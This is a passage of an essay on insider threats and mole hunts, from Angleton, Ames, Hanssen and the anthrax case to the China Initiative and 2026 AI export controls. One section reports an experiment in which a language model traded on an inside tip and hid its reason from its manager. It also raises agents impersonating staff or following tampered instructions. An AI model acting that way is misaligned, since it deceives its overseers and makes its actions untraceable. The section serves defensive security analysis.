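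Neither law names anyone. Kovich, who had put his case to a Senate committee in 1978, eventually received a six-figure settlement, according to The New York Sun, though Royden writes that the money went to his family. Karlow received close to $500,000 and a secret medal in 1989, presumably under the second law, 26 years after he was forced to resign. His claim depended on a finding by the head of the agency that had wronged him.

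### Norway, Canada and Britain

Angleton also passed Golitsyn's ideas to allied services. In Norway they led to the 1965 arrest of Ingeborg Lygren, a secretary in the military intelligence service who had worked at the Norwegian embassy in Moscow. The authorities held her for about three months and released her for lack of evidence. Gunvor Galtung Haavik, a foreign ministry secretary who had worked at the same embassy before her, went on passing documents to the KGB until her arrest in 1977. She confessed but died before her trial. As with Karlow, a vague clue fitted at least two people, and investigators settled on the wrong one.

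By 1970, senior officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were convinced, correctly, that their security service had a spy. One of them suspected Leslie James Bennett, a civilian who worked on Soviet counterintelligence. Angleton respected Bennett and at first defended him. Then in early 1972 Golitsyn read the Canadian files, wrote down three names and, after some thought, chose Bennett's. Angleton then pressed the Canadians relentlessly to remove Bennett, according to a CIA officer's memo published by The Intercept. They removed him that year, although he had passed his polygraph tests and there was no substantial evidence against him, according to Cram's essay in *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993). In 1993 the Canadian government cleared Bennett and paid him C$150,000.

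The spy was almost certainly Gilles Brunet, a sergeant in the same service who spent far more than his salary on nightclubs and foreign resorts. Brunet died in 1984 without facing charges. A former head of KGB counterintelligence later confirmed that the Soviets had a valuable agent in the service, but did not name him.

The British case has never been fully settled. From 1963, officers of the security service MI5 investigated their deputy head, Graham Mitchell, and then their head, Roger Hollis, as possible Soviet agents. After the suspicion became public in 1981, Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that the investigations had not supported it. A good argument for Hollis's innocence is that MI5 caught several Soviet agents in Britain whom Michel Goleniewski, a Polish defector, had exposed. A mole at the head of MI5 would have helped them escape. He might have sacrificed one or two to protect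 himself, but losing all of them would have seriously damaged Soviet intelligence.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had worked for the British, also said that Hollis had never been a Soviet agent. Hollis's accusers have replied that he worked for Soviet military intelligence, so the KGB would not have known. This is possible, because the two services did run separate agents, and records in Moscow could in principle settle it. But the reply only gives a reason to discount the best available witnesses, and adds no evidence against Hollis. The published evidence favours his innocence but cannot prove it.

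### Did Ames prove Angleton right?

Angleton's defenders can point out that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the British and West German services, among others. Robarge thinks this record justified Angleton in presuming that the CIA had been penetrated too. Tennent Bagley, one of the two CIA officers who first debriefed Nosenko, argued for decades that Nosenko was a plant, although Royden writes that Bagley reportedly believed him at first, which Bagley denied. Bagley also defended Angleton, complaining that critics had invented a "paranoid" Angleton so that they could dismiss real Soviet deceptions as fantasies. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) records a conference at which Bagley argued that any verdict on Angleton had to be tentative because so much was still secret on both sides. Robarge also thinks that the dispute over Nosenko can't be fully resolved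 while the original files remain classified.

Aldrich Ames is the obvious example in defence of the mole hunt. His spying was the CIA's worst security loss in its first 47 years, according to AFIO's *Aldrich Ames, CIA mole* (2026). He began spying for the KGB in 1985, more than ten years after Angleton's dismissal, so he was not the mole Angleton had been looking for. But his case shows that a KGB agent could work inside the CIA for years, and that it was reasonable to search for one.

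It does not show that Angleton's method worked. A general record of penetration makes it more likely that there is a mole somewhere, but only evidence about individuals can show who it is. Angleton's only source of such evidence was Golitsyn, whose accusations, apart from the one against Orlov, identified nobody whom later inquiries found to be a spy. Two foreign agents got into the CIA while Angleton was in charge, though his admirers credit him with keeping the KGB out. Cram identifies one as Karl Koecher, who worked for Czechoslovak intelligence, and the other as a long-term agent of China. Koecher joined the agency only in 1973, after the main mole hunt was over. The Chinese agent worked undetected throughout the hunt, while Angleton largely ignored services other than the Soviet ones.

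The method might even have hidden Ames. The later hunt started because Soviet sources were disappearing and dying, and investigators could ask who had known about them. Ames betrayed Polyakov, among others, and the Soviets executed him. Anyone who believed, as Angleton did, that Polyakov had been working for the KGB all along would not have seen his disappearance as a loss and would have had no reason to investigate it.

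## How a real insider benefits from or causes suspicion of someone else

James Angleton often saw Soviet deception where there was none. About a decade after he left the CIA, the KGB did mislead the agency to protect a mole, Aldrich Ames. A guilty insider can also benefit from mistaken suspicion without such help, by waiting while investigators pursue someone else. Some insiders have read the case file, and others have posed as helpful colleagues. Only some of these behaviors count as blame shifting, meaning any act by which a real insider steers suspicion towards someone else.

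### An inquiry aimed elsewhere

In late 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow, admitted to a CIA officer in Vienna that he had been involved with the KGB. Another guard then told investigators that Lonetree had let KGB officers into the embassy. A break-in seemed to explain why the CIA was losing its Soviet sources, because intruders could have read the files there. The guard took back his statement, but the CIA team studying the losses spent months on the theory. Orleans (2025) writes in *Beautiful in Another Context* that CIA officers questioned Lonetree at length after his court martial in August 1987 and concluded that he had not helped the KGB penetrate the CIA's Moscow station.

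Lonetree was guilty of some wrongdoing, but Ames was responsible for most of the losses. In September 1987 Ames wrote to the KGB speculating that the Lonetree case, which he had done nothing to cause, would draw attention away from him.

The CIA had so few people investigating its losses that time spent on any wrong suspect helped Ames. In 1988 the only investigator on the case began an inquiry into a colleague who was spending far more than his salary. It lasted about a year, and the money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. When a tip about Ames's wealth arrived in November 1989, the same investigator took it up, but he then left for a two-month training course and nobody replaced him. When he returned, he worked on other leads.

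Ames said his money came from his wife's family in Colombia. An investigator who had just cleared someone else whose money had a similar explanation may have found this easier to believe. In 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá, relying on very little information, reported that the family was well off, and the CIA paused its inquiry into Ames that autumn.

An investigator who spent a year on each of forty suspects, in random order, would take about twenty years on average to reach the guilty one. Briefly checking all forty before examining anyone closely would be much faster.

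### An insider who reads the case file

The FBI never meant to put documents about its mole hunt on its general case database, because many people at the bureau distrusted the system's security. Staff uploaded many of them anyway because of poor training and mistakes. Robert Hanssen came across them in the spring of 1999 and, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, learned Brian Kelley's name within a day.

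Hanssen told the inspectors that he decided to warn the KGB about the investigation to "save" Kelley. This is a flattering account of his motives. He also said that the case offered the excitement he craved from espionage, and he told the Russians that he needed money. The inspectors concluded that he began spying again for two reasons, his debts and his discovery of the case file, which the FBI had failed to protect.

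Hanssen also learned from the file that the FBI was looking at the wrong agency. He did not need to add to the evidence against Kelley, and the inspectors' public summary describes no attempt to do so. An insider who knows that investigators are looking elsewhere can choose when to stop spying and when it is safe to continue.

After Hanssen approached a Russian officer in a garage in 1993, he monitored the FBI's investigation of the incident through the bureau's computer system and asked other FBI employees to run searches on the officer for him. Anyone who later checked who had looked up the officer could have found those colleagues' names first. The colleagues would have had to remember, perhaps years later, that they had run the searches as a favour.

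### An insider who offers to help

While running a unit at FBI headquarters in the early 1990s, Hanssen broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors and opened highly sensitive documents about Soviet counterintelligence. He grew nervous and reported it to management as a flaw he had discovered in the Bureau's computer security. Nobody questioned him about the intrusion. FBI computer specialists later found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his work computer. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences.

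The flaw Hanssen reported was real, and an honest employee who found it would have reported it too. An organization needs such reports and would soon stop getting them if it treated everyone who made one as a suspect. But managers could have thanked him and still checked which documents he had opened and how long he had waited before coming forward. Demonstrating a flaw rarely requires reading many files. Security staff can avoid singling anyone out by making the same check after every report.

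An insider who volunteers information can also draw suspicion to himself. In November 1991 investigators interviewed Ames, among many others, about how his office had worked when the losses began. He twice mentioned that he had once received a security violation for failing to lock a safe containing case histories and the combinations to other safes. He was apparently suggesting another way the secrets could have escaped, but the remark seems to have made the investigators more suspicious of him. It was weak evidence by itself, because an honest officer might also mention an old lapse that troubled him.

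### The KGB's false explanations

The KGB arrested the sources Ames had betrayed so quickly that the CIA was bound to look for an explanation. From at least 1986, the KGB tried to supply one that did not involve a mole. Orleans describes two such stories, one that Soviet technicians had penetrated the CIA's Moscow station and another that brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work had exposed the sources. An anonymous writer claiming to be a KGB officer sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn in support of the first story. The CIA later concluded that no such KGB officer existed.

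The KGB also spread word among its own staff that the culprit was Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1985. Howard had almost certainly betrayed some sources, which made him easy to blame for the other losses. But the CIA had dismissed him in 1983, so he could not have known about operations that began later. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reports that by 1988 CIA staff had told the FBI that Howard's betrayal could not explain all the losses. Investigators who have found one real culprit still need to check that person's access against every loss.

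The most elaborate deception used Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer whose teams followed CIA staff around Moscow. In May 1987 he approached the CIA's station chief on the overnight train to Leningrad and offered to spy. He soon warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the Americans, and volunteers matching his descriptions appeared. He then supplied a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources arrested in 1985 and 1986, and blamed every arrest on Soviet surveillance and American mistakes.

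Zhomov's information was true, but it was poor evidence that he was honest. The KGB controlled the volunteers, so it could make his prediction come true, and it lost little by naming people it had already arrested. But the CIA's Soviet division had an informal rule that the KGB never used its own staff officers as plants, for fear that they would defect. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about this rule. If so, he showed the KGB what kind of source the CIA was most likely to trust.

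CIA officers had doubts from the start. Zhomov avoided hard questions and insisted on deciding when to make contact. He said his marriage was failing, but a former colleague who defected in 1989 described him as happily married. In July 1990 the CIA tried to smuggle him out of the country, but he did not turn up. According to Orleans, nobody in the Soviet division ever accepted Zhomov's explanation of the losses as fact.

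Nevertheless, the operation cast suspicion on an innocent man. In 1989 some of Zhomov's information apparently led the CIA to discount Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, as possibly under KGB control. Ames was one of the few officers who disagreed. He may simply have judged the case correctly, since he did not know that Zhomov was a plant and even warned the KGB about him.

The KGB's deceptions probably helped Ames less than neglect by the FBI and CIA did, though it is hard to say how much time the deceptions gained him. They created work for a very small team, and Zhomov's false volunteers occupied most of the Moscow station. But the FBI's counterintelligence experts were convinced by 1988 that a person had betrayed the sources, and the two agencies did not begin a joint investigation until 1991. The inspectors who reviewed the case blamed inattention by FBI management and the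 CIA's failure to share what it knew about Ames.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI wrongly pursued one scientist and later blamed another, who had been helping with the investigation.

The first was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland from 1997 to 1999. Many people told the FBI they suspected him, and by August 2002 it was widely known that investigators were interested in him. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) lists the grounds. Hatfill had had access to the Ames strain of anthrax used in the letters, and he seemed to know how an attack by mail would work. In 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic used against anthrax.

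None of this was strong evidence. Other staff at the laboratory had access to the strain, scientists in biological defence often devised attack scenarios for training, and Hatfill had a persistent infection for which Cipro was a suitable treatment. By 2007 investigators had concluded from genetic tests that the spores came from one flask, kept in rooms he had never been able to enter. As in the Wen Ho Lee case, who came under suspicion depended on what investigators thought had been taken, but here identifying the material more precisely cleared the suspect. In 2008 the government settled Hatfill's lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

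The flask belonged to Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at the same laboratory, who had been advising the FBI since the early days of the case. In January 2002 he gave agents sketches and photographs suggesting that the mailed spores resembled a former colleague's cultures and not his own. He also suspected a researcher who lived in New Jersey, where the letters were mailed. When agents asked why this man would have done it, Ivins called him "a mean guy who liked to poke people in the chest". At other times he suggested former managers, a scientist at another laboratory, and a current colleague. He also emailed himself a 12-point memo, which agents found in his house, arguing that two of his closest friends were responsible. According to the Department of Justice, investigators ruled out everyone he named.

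These accusations are weak evidence of guilt, though the department treated them as signs of a guilty conscience. Investigators were asking scientists for ideas, and many presumably innocent people had named Hatfill. The department also accepts that in early 2002 Ivins believed his flask lacked the unusual variants found in the letters, so he may have offered the photographs honestly. The memo is stranger, but Ivins had serious mental health problems, and he had apparently kept the memo to himself.

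The samples he gave the FBI are more troubling. In February 2002 he submitted one from the flask, but the FBI's sample repository rejected it because it was in the wrong kind of tube, and a laboratory destroyed it. His second sample, in April, contained none of the four variants that investigators later used to identify the flask. A duplicate of the February sample, which had survived at a university in Arizona, contained all four. When investigators took 30 fresh samples according to the official instructions, they found at least three of the variants every time.

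Ivins said that a technician might have prepared the April sample, or that he had not received the instructions and had used his usual method, which would have missed the variants. The department replied that Ivins had attended a meeting less than two weeks earlier at which his supervisor warned against that method, but it still described the error as "unresolved and unexplained". Someone hiding the source of the spores would have had a strong reason to submit a misleading sample, but a careless scientist could have submitted the same one.

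Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no defence lawyer tested the evidence in court. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found that it could not by itself establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it.

The department's case also relies on the unusual late hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory before each mailing, and on its elimination of everyone else with access to the flask. The hours count against him, particularly as he could not explain them. Eliminating the others is reliable only if the list of people with access was complete and each person was checked properly. The FBI's mistaken certainty about Brian Kelley shows that this kind of reasoning can fail. If Ivins was guilty, he spent years advising the investigation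 and directing it towards colleagues; otherwise, he was its second innocent suspect and the real sender escaped.

### What a denunciation is worth

An accusation by a colleague is evidence, but its strength depends on who might be making it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people had access to a stolen file, one of them took it, and honest colleagues report a guilty person 10% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. A report from an honest colleague then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the chance that the person named is guilty from 1% to about 9%.

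Suppose the thief also reports one innocent colleague, chosen at random. The chance that a given innocent person is reported roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. The likelihood ratio falls to 5, and the chance that a reported person is guilty falls to about 5%. Because investigators cannot tell which report came from the thief, the honest reports also lose half their value as evidence.

A more careful thief would name whoever best fits the investigators' idea of a culprit, perhaps someone with debts and a recent trip abroad. If the thief always does this, a report against that person is a sign of innocence, because it is certain to arrive if the person is innocent and only 10% likely to arrive if the person is the thief. Real insiders are less predictable, so it makes sense to give the report little weight. A report against anyone else keeps its full value of about 9%. Investigators may therefore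 learn more from a surprising name than from the obvious one, although they will probably find the obvious one more convincing.

As with screening tests, a second report helps only if it is independent. If two colleagues each noticed something themselves and report guilty and innocent people at the original rates, their two reports raise the chance of guilt to about 50%. If the second colleague is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 9%. One insider can start a rumour that several honest people then report to the security office.

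Details that investigators can check are more useful than the accusation itself. The CIA employee who reported Ames in 1989 described his expensive house and sudden improvement in finances, and pointed out that Ames had known about the lost sources. Investigators could use property and bank records to confirm or refute most of this, whatever the employee's motives. By contrast, Ivins's remark about a colleague who poked people in the chest gave the FBI nothing useful to check.

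### When an AI agent acts under an employee's name

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can also make it unclear who did what. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records may show the employee opening files they have never seen. The agent may have opened them because it misinterpreted a request or because someone else tampered with its instructions. An employee who did steal the files could also blame the agent.

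Suppose that in a given year half of all malicious insiders, but only one innocent employee in 1,000, would make an unusual bulk download. The likelihood ratio is 500, so in the imaginary lab with 5,000 staff and two insiders, such a download would mean about a 17% chance of guilt. Now suppose that agents make similar downloads under the names of 5% of innocent staff. The ratio falls to 10 and the chance of guilt to 0.4%. A security team that kept its old rule would accuse many more innocent people, but dismissing every such alert as the work of an agent would mean missing a real thief.

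In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that AI systems can themselves be insiders, because organizations trust them with access they could use to cause harm. They warn that such a system might impersonate someone to gain more access, and that an outsider or a malicious employee might secretly give it harmful instructions. They add that nobody has settled who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. Without a clear rule, an employer may blame the person whose name is on the account.

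An agent's own account of its actions is not enough to settle the matter. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a language model traded shares on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. They caution that this need not involve human-like intent, but the result is still a good reason to rely on records made by other software. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the identity of the employee it works for. The records should show which agent acted, who gave it the task, and what other instructions or documents it had read. Neither the agent nor the employee should be able to alter them.

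### Protecting an inquiry from the insider

After the Hanssen case, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI be alerted immediately when anyone opened a sensitive case without authority. It also recommended audits to find employees who were using the computers to check whether they were under investigation. In 2003 the FBI was still relying on the agents in charge of each case to review afterwards who had opened it. Every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could open every case in the division.

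Some people will open a mole-hunt file out of curiosity, particularly if they have heard rumours, so opening one is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove guilt. Someone who had no access to the lost material should review the access records, because otherwise the reviewer might be the insider.

The inspectors also recommended written rules for removing possible suspects from espionage investigations. Such rules need to apply before anyone is under suspicion. In 1990 the CIA moved Ames to its Counterintelligence Center, which was investigating the losses he had caused. He was then one of many people who had known about the lost sources, and that should have been enough to keep him out of the center.

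An investigation often cannot be completely separated from its possible suspects, because the people who understand what was stolen are usually the people who had access to it. The FBI needed anthrax experts, and an AI lab investigating a theft of model weights would need engineers who work with those weights. Investigators can still use these experts' knowledge without depending on their honesty. In the anthrax case, investigators could check what Ivins had given them against a duplicate sample in Arizona, which he could not reach. A lab could keep copies of its access records outside the affected team and have an outside specialist repeat any important analysis.

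Each lead also needs a test independent of the person who supplied it. The defector who knew Zhomov gave the CIA such a test. The report from Bogotá about Ames's in-laws was not an adequate test because it did not trace the money he was spending.

Secrecy can also weaken an investigation. The CIA's investigators were reluctant to seek financial expertise elsewhere in the agency, let alone from the FBI, partly because the suspects were colleagues. This protected the suspects' privacy but left a difficult financial inquiry to an officer with little training for it. An organization can restrict suspects' names to a small group that still includes a financial specialist and an outside reviewer with access to the whole file.

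## Nationality and background as grounds for suspicion

Many security offices find it easiest to suspect someone with ties to a rival country. Such ties helped make Wen Ho Lee a suspect. Ties of this kind have some value as evidence because governments exploit them. The dispute is over how much weight they deserve, and whether to judge people by nationality or by their particular contacts and conduct.

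### Why foreign ties can matter

Intelligence services prefer to recruit people they can persuade or pressure. They may share a language and a sense of loyalty with an engineer working abroad, and they can threaten the engineer's relatives at home. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, so an engineer with parents in Shanghai may be unable to refuse a request safely and could betray an employer unwillingly.

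Some convicted spies fit this pattern. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a Chinese-born US Navy sailor, of espionage. Prosecutors had accused him of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, and a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*. The two foreign agents who got into the CIA in James Angleton's time were also born abroad, Karl Koecher in Czechoslovakia and Larry Wu-Tai Chin in China. Leandro Aragoncillo, the FBI analyst who passed documents to Philippine officials, was born in the Philippines.

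Foreign nationals may also be harder to vet. The Washington Times (2026) describes a letter objecting that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access to American national laboratories, and arguing that screening could not identify which of them belonged to the Chinese Communist Party. If an employer can examine an American applicant's past thoroughly but can see little of a Chinese applicant's, a clean check is weaker evidence that the Chinese applicant is innocent. This is probably the best argument for giving weight to nationality itself, because it holds even if spies are equally common in both groups.

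### The senators' letters

On April 29, 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks wrote to nine companies that develop AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Their standard letter appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The senators asked how each company vets and monitors staff, how many people can access its model weights, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. They also asked how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them can access the weights, and which roles are closed to them.

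The senators cited a 2025 report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or financial ties to the mainland are particularly vulnerable to pressure. The senators asked the companies to answer by May 26, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave the deadline as May 20. None of the companies appears to have published its reply.

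Most of the questions would be worth asking about staff of any nationality. The count of Chinese nationals is a poor measure of the danger the senators described, because it omits American citizens whose parents live in Shanghai but includes Chinese citizens whose whole families live in California.

### Linwei Ding

The senators' main example was Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that three years later, while a Chinese start-up was courting him, he began stealing confidential files that described the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended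 or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

The U.S. Department of Justice pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said he planned to help raise China's computing infrastructure to the international level. It also said he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. His lawyers replied that he had copied notes for his own use and wanted to found a company, as many engineers do. According to The Wire China, they also argued that prosecutors had no evidence he forwarded the files to anyone.

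On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven convictions for espionage and upheld his seven for theft. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote that the evidence merely suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

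The theft convictions show that an AI company can have a real insider threat with strong foreign ties. But many Google engineers share Ding's nationality, and other facts distinguished him from them. He copied files and hid his ties to Chinese companies, and the indictment alleged that he had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China. Any one of these would justify an inquiry into an employee of any nationality.

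The letters went out before Chhabria's ruling and relied on the Justice Department's view that Chinese national policy had motivated Ding. That motive is compatible with the ruling, because a person can respond to a government's subsidies without working for it. Theft for private gain is still serious. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, was also convicted of theft of trade secrets and received 46 months in prison for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

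### How little nationality says about one person

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. If 70% of a lab's innocent staff fit that description, then even if every malicious insider did too, fitting it would multiply the odds that someone was a malicious insider by only about 1.4.

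A narrower category can be more informative. Suppose that 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 staff belong to a group in which one person in 1,000 is an insider, and that the rate among the other 4,000 is one in 10,000. These invented figures favour the case for suspicion, since nobody has shown that any group at an AI lab has ten times the insider rate of its colleagues. The lab should expect 1 insider in the group and 0.4 outside it. Still, 999 of the group's 1,000 members would be innocent, and a security office that watched only the group would miss 29% of the expected insiders.

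The office would also draw the wrong conclusion from its results. Suppose it catches 80% of insiders in the group it watches closely and 10% of those elsewhere. On average, it will catch 0.8 insiders from the group and 0.04 from everyone else. Per head, the group will appear to have 80 times the insider rate of other staff, although the true rate is only ten times as high. Even if the true rates were equal, the group's would appear eight times as high. Arrest figures are therefore a poor guide to how much more dangerous a group is if investigators have concentrated on it.

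An adversary can respond to suspicion of one nationality or background by recruiting people outside that group. China has recruited Americans without Chinese ancestry, including Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, and Ron Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer. Both had money troubles. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen had no family in the Soviet Union and approached the KGB themselves.

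### Suspects and spies at wartime Los Alamos

The laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs is a good test of whether background helps identify spies, because security officers watched its staff closely and historians now know who several of the spies were. The officers distrusted its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and several friends had been communists. They followed him and opposed his clearance, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, overruled them in July 1943. Oppenheimer then gave them a better reason for concern when he lied about a friend's approach to him about passing information to the Soviet Union. No convincing evidence has emerged that he spied.

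Security agents also compiled a file on Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. The file accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat later recalled that he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but that the agents had invented conversations, which were easy to disprove because the file gave their dates. A vaguer accusation that a Pole might sympathize with the wrong side would have been much harder to answer.

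Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, was giving the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist from New York, was doing the same. Fuchs confessed in 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. In the 1990s he came close to publicly admitting the espionage.

Two other Americans at the laboratory, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, also passed on secrets, so three of the four known Soviet sources there were born in the United States. An investigation of everyone born abroad would have included Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and many others without whom the project would have gone much more slowly.

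A search based on politics would have done better. All four sources at Los Alamos were communists or sympathizers, and British security had reports of Fuchs's communism when it cleared him. The Americans relied on that clearance. But such sympathies were common among physicists of Oppenheimer's generation, and they put him under suspicion too. These cases therefore support looking carefully at each person's history without treating what turns up as proof.

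### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. One of its goals was to find "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities and laboratories who might be passing technology to China. The department defended the programme by saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

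That figure is a reason to spend money on countering Chinese espionage, but it does not show how likely a scientist with ties to China is to be a spy, because it covers only people who have already been charged.

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so any count is approximate. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against 148 people, about 130 of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. About 23 others concerned research integrity, usually a failure to disclose Chinese funding or posts.

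| Status in December 2021 | People |
|---|---|
| Convicted or pleaded guilty | 40 |
| Case pending, defendant out of reach of American courts | 71 |
| Case pending, other defendants | 24 |
| Case ended without a conviction | 13 |

Of the 53 defendants whose cases had ended, 75% were convicted. The rate in federal criminal cases generally is about 90%, so prosecutors were losing or dropping an unusually large share of cases. Critics often cite the share of all defendants convicted, 27%, but this makes the programme look worse than it was because most of the others had not faced trial.

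Some of the convictions were important. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aviation trade secrets. A month later another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of tax offences and of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Lieber had hidden a specific paid relationship that investigators could establish from contracts and bank records.

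Anming Hu, a Chinese-born engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021 on charges of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA. FBI agents had followed him and his son for almost two years without finding espionage. One agent admitted at trial that he had wrongly told the university that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that prosecutors could not show that Hu had misled NASA.

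Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, of concealing Chinese affiliations when he applied for Energy Department funding. They dropped the case in January 2022, 371 days after his arrest, when department officials said he had not been required to disclose the affiliations. Much of the Chinese money that prosecutors had highlighted was for MIT, not Chen.

Similar mistakes predated the initiative. In 2014 federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist in Ohio, over her use of a colleague's password to look up dam data and her account of meeting a former classmate who was a Chinese official. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, and in 2022 the Commerce Department agreed to pay her about $1.8 million. In 2015 agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending colleagues in China the design of a restricted device called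 a pocket heater. Prosecutors dropped that case too after experts explained that his emails concerned a different device.

None of these four people faced an espionage charge. An expert who read Xi's emails before the arrest could have found the error, just as a weapons designer could have corrected the FBI's account of the W-88 leak. In the cases of Hu and Gang Chen, the government shifted its focus from technology transfer to disclosure rules, which were unclear and loosely followed by many researchers. Investigators who examine the paperwork of people with ties to one country more closely than other people's will find more violations among them, whether or not they are less honest.

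Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review found no evidence that bias drove the prosecutors' decisions, and he defended their concern about China. But he thought grouping the cases under one name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting conduct linked to China or viewed people with ties there differently. The department kept prosecuting Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

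In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package. In the accompanying report, the committee told the department to restore the programme's policies. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, said this was necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology. Samson reports that lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 after objections from 82 organizations and from members of Congress.

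Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned without its name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". In *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026), he described a large increase in investigations of researchers linked to China but said most had not led to charges. His impression comes from the cases of people who hire him, so it is useful evidence of a change but cannot establish its size.

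### Export rules and the June 2026 order

Some American rules depend on a person's citizenship, regardless of whether the employer trusts them. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. The employer may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can see a file that a colleague opens every day. The rule does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons.

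Companies in aerospace and semiconductors have worked with the rule for decades. According to Just Security, AI makes the rule harder to apply because a model can produce controlled information on demand. A foreign employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive such information from the model, even if no file on the company's servers contained it.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on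 June 30 after negotiations. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weaknesses found with it were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government had not published the order when lawyers first analysed it, so outsiders relied mainly on Anthropic's account of the reasons. If that account is right, foreign employees lost access because of a product flaw, and nobody had accused any of them of anything. Five Democratic senators later cited the order as an example of the administration overstepping, according to CyberScoop.

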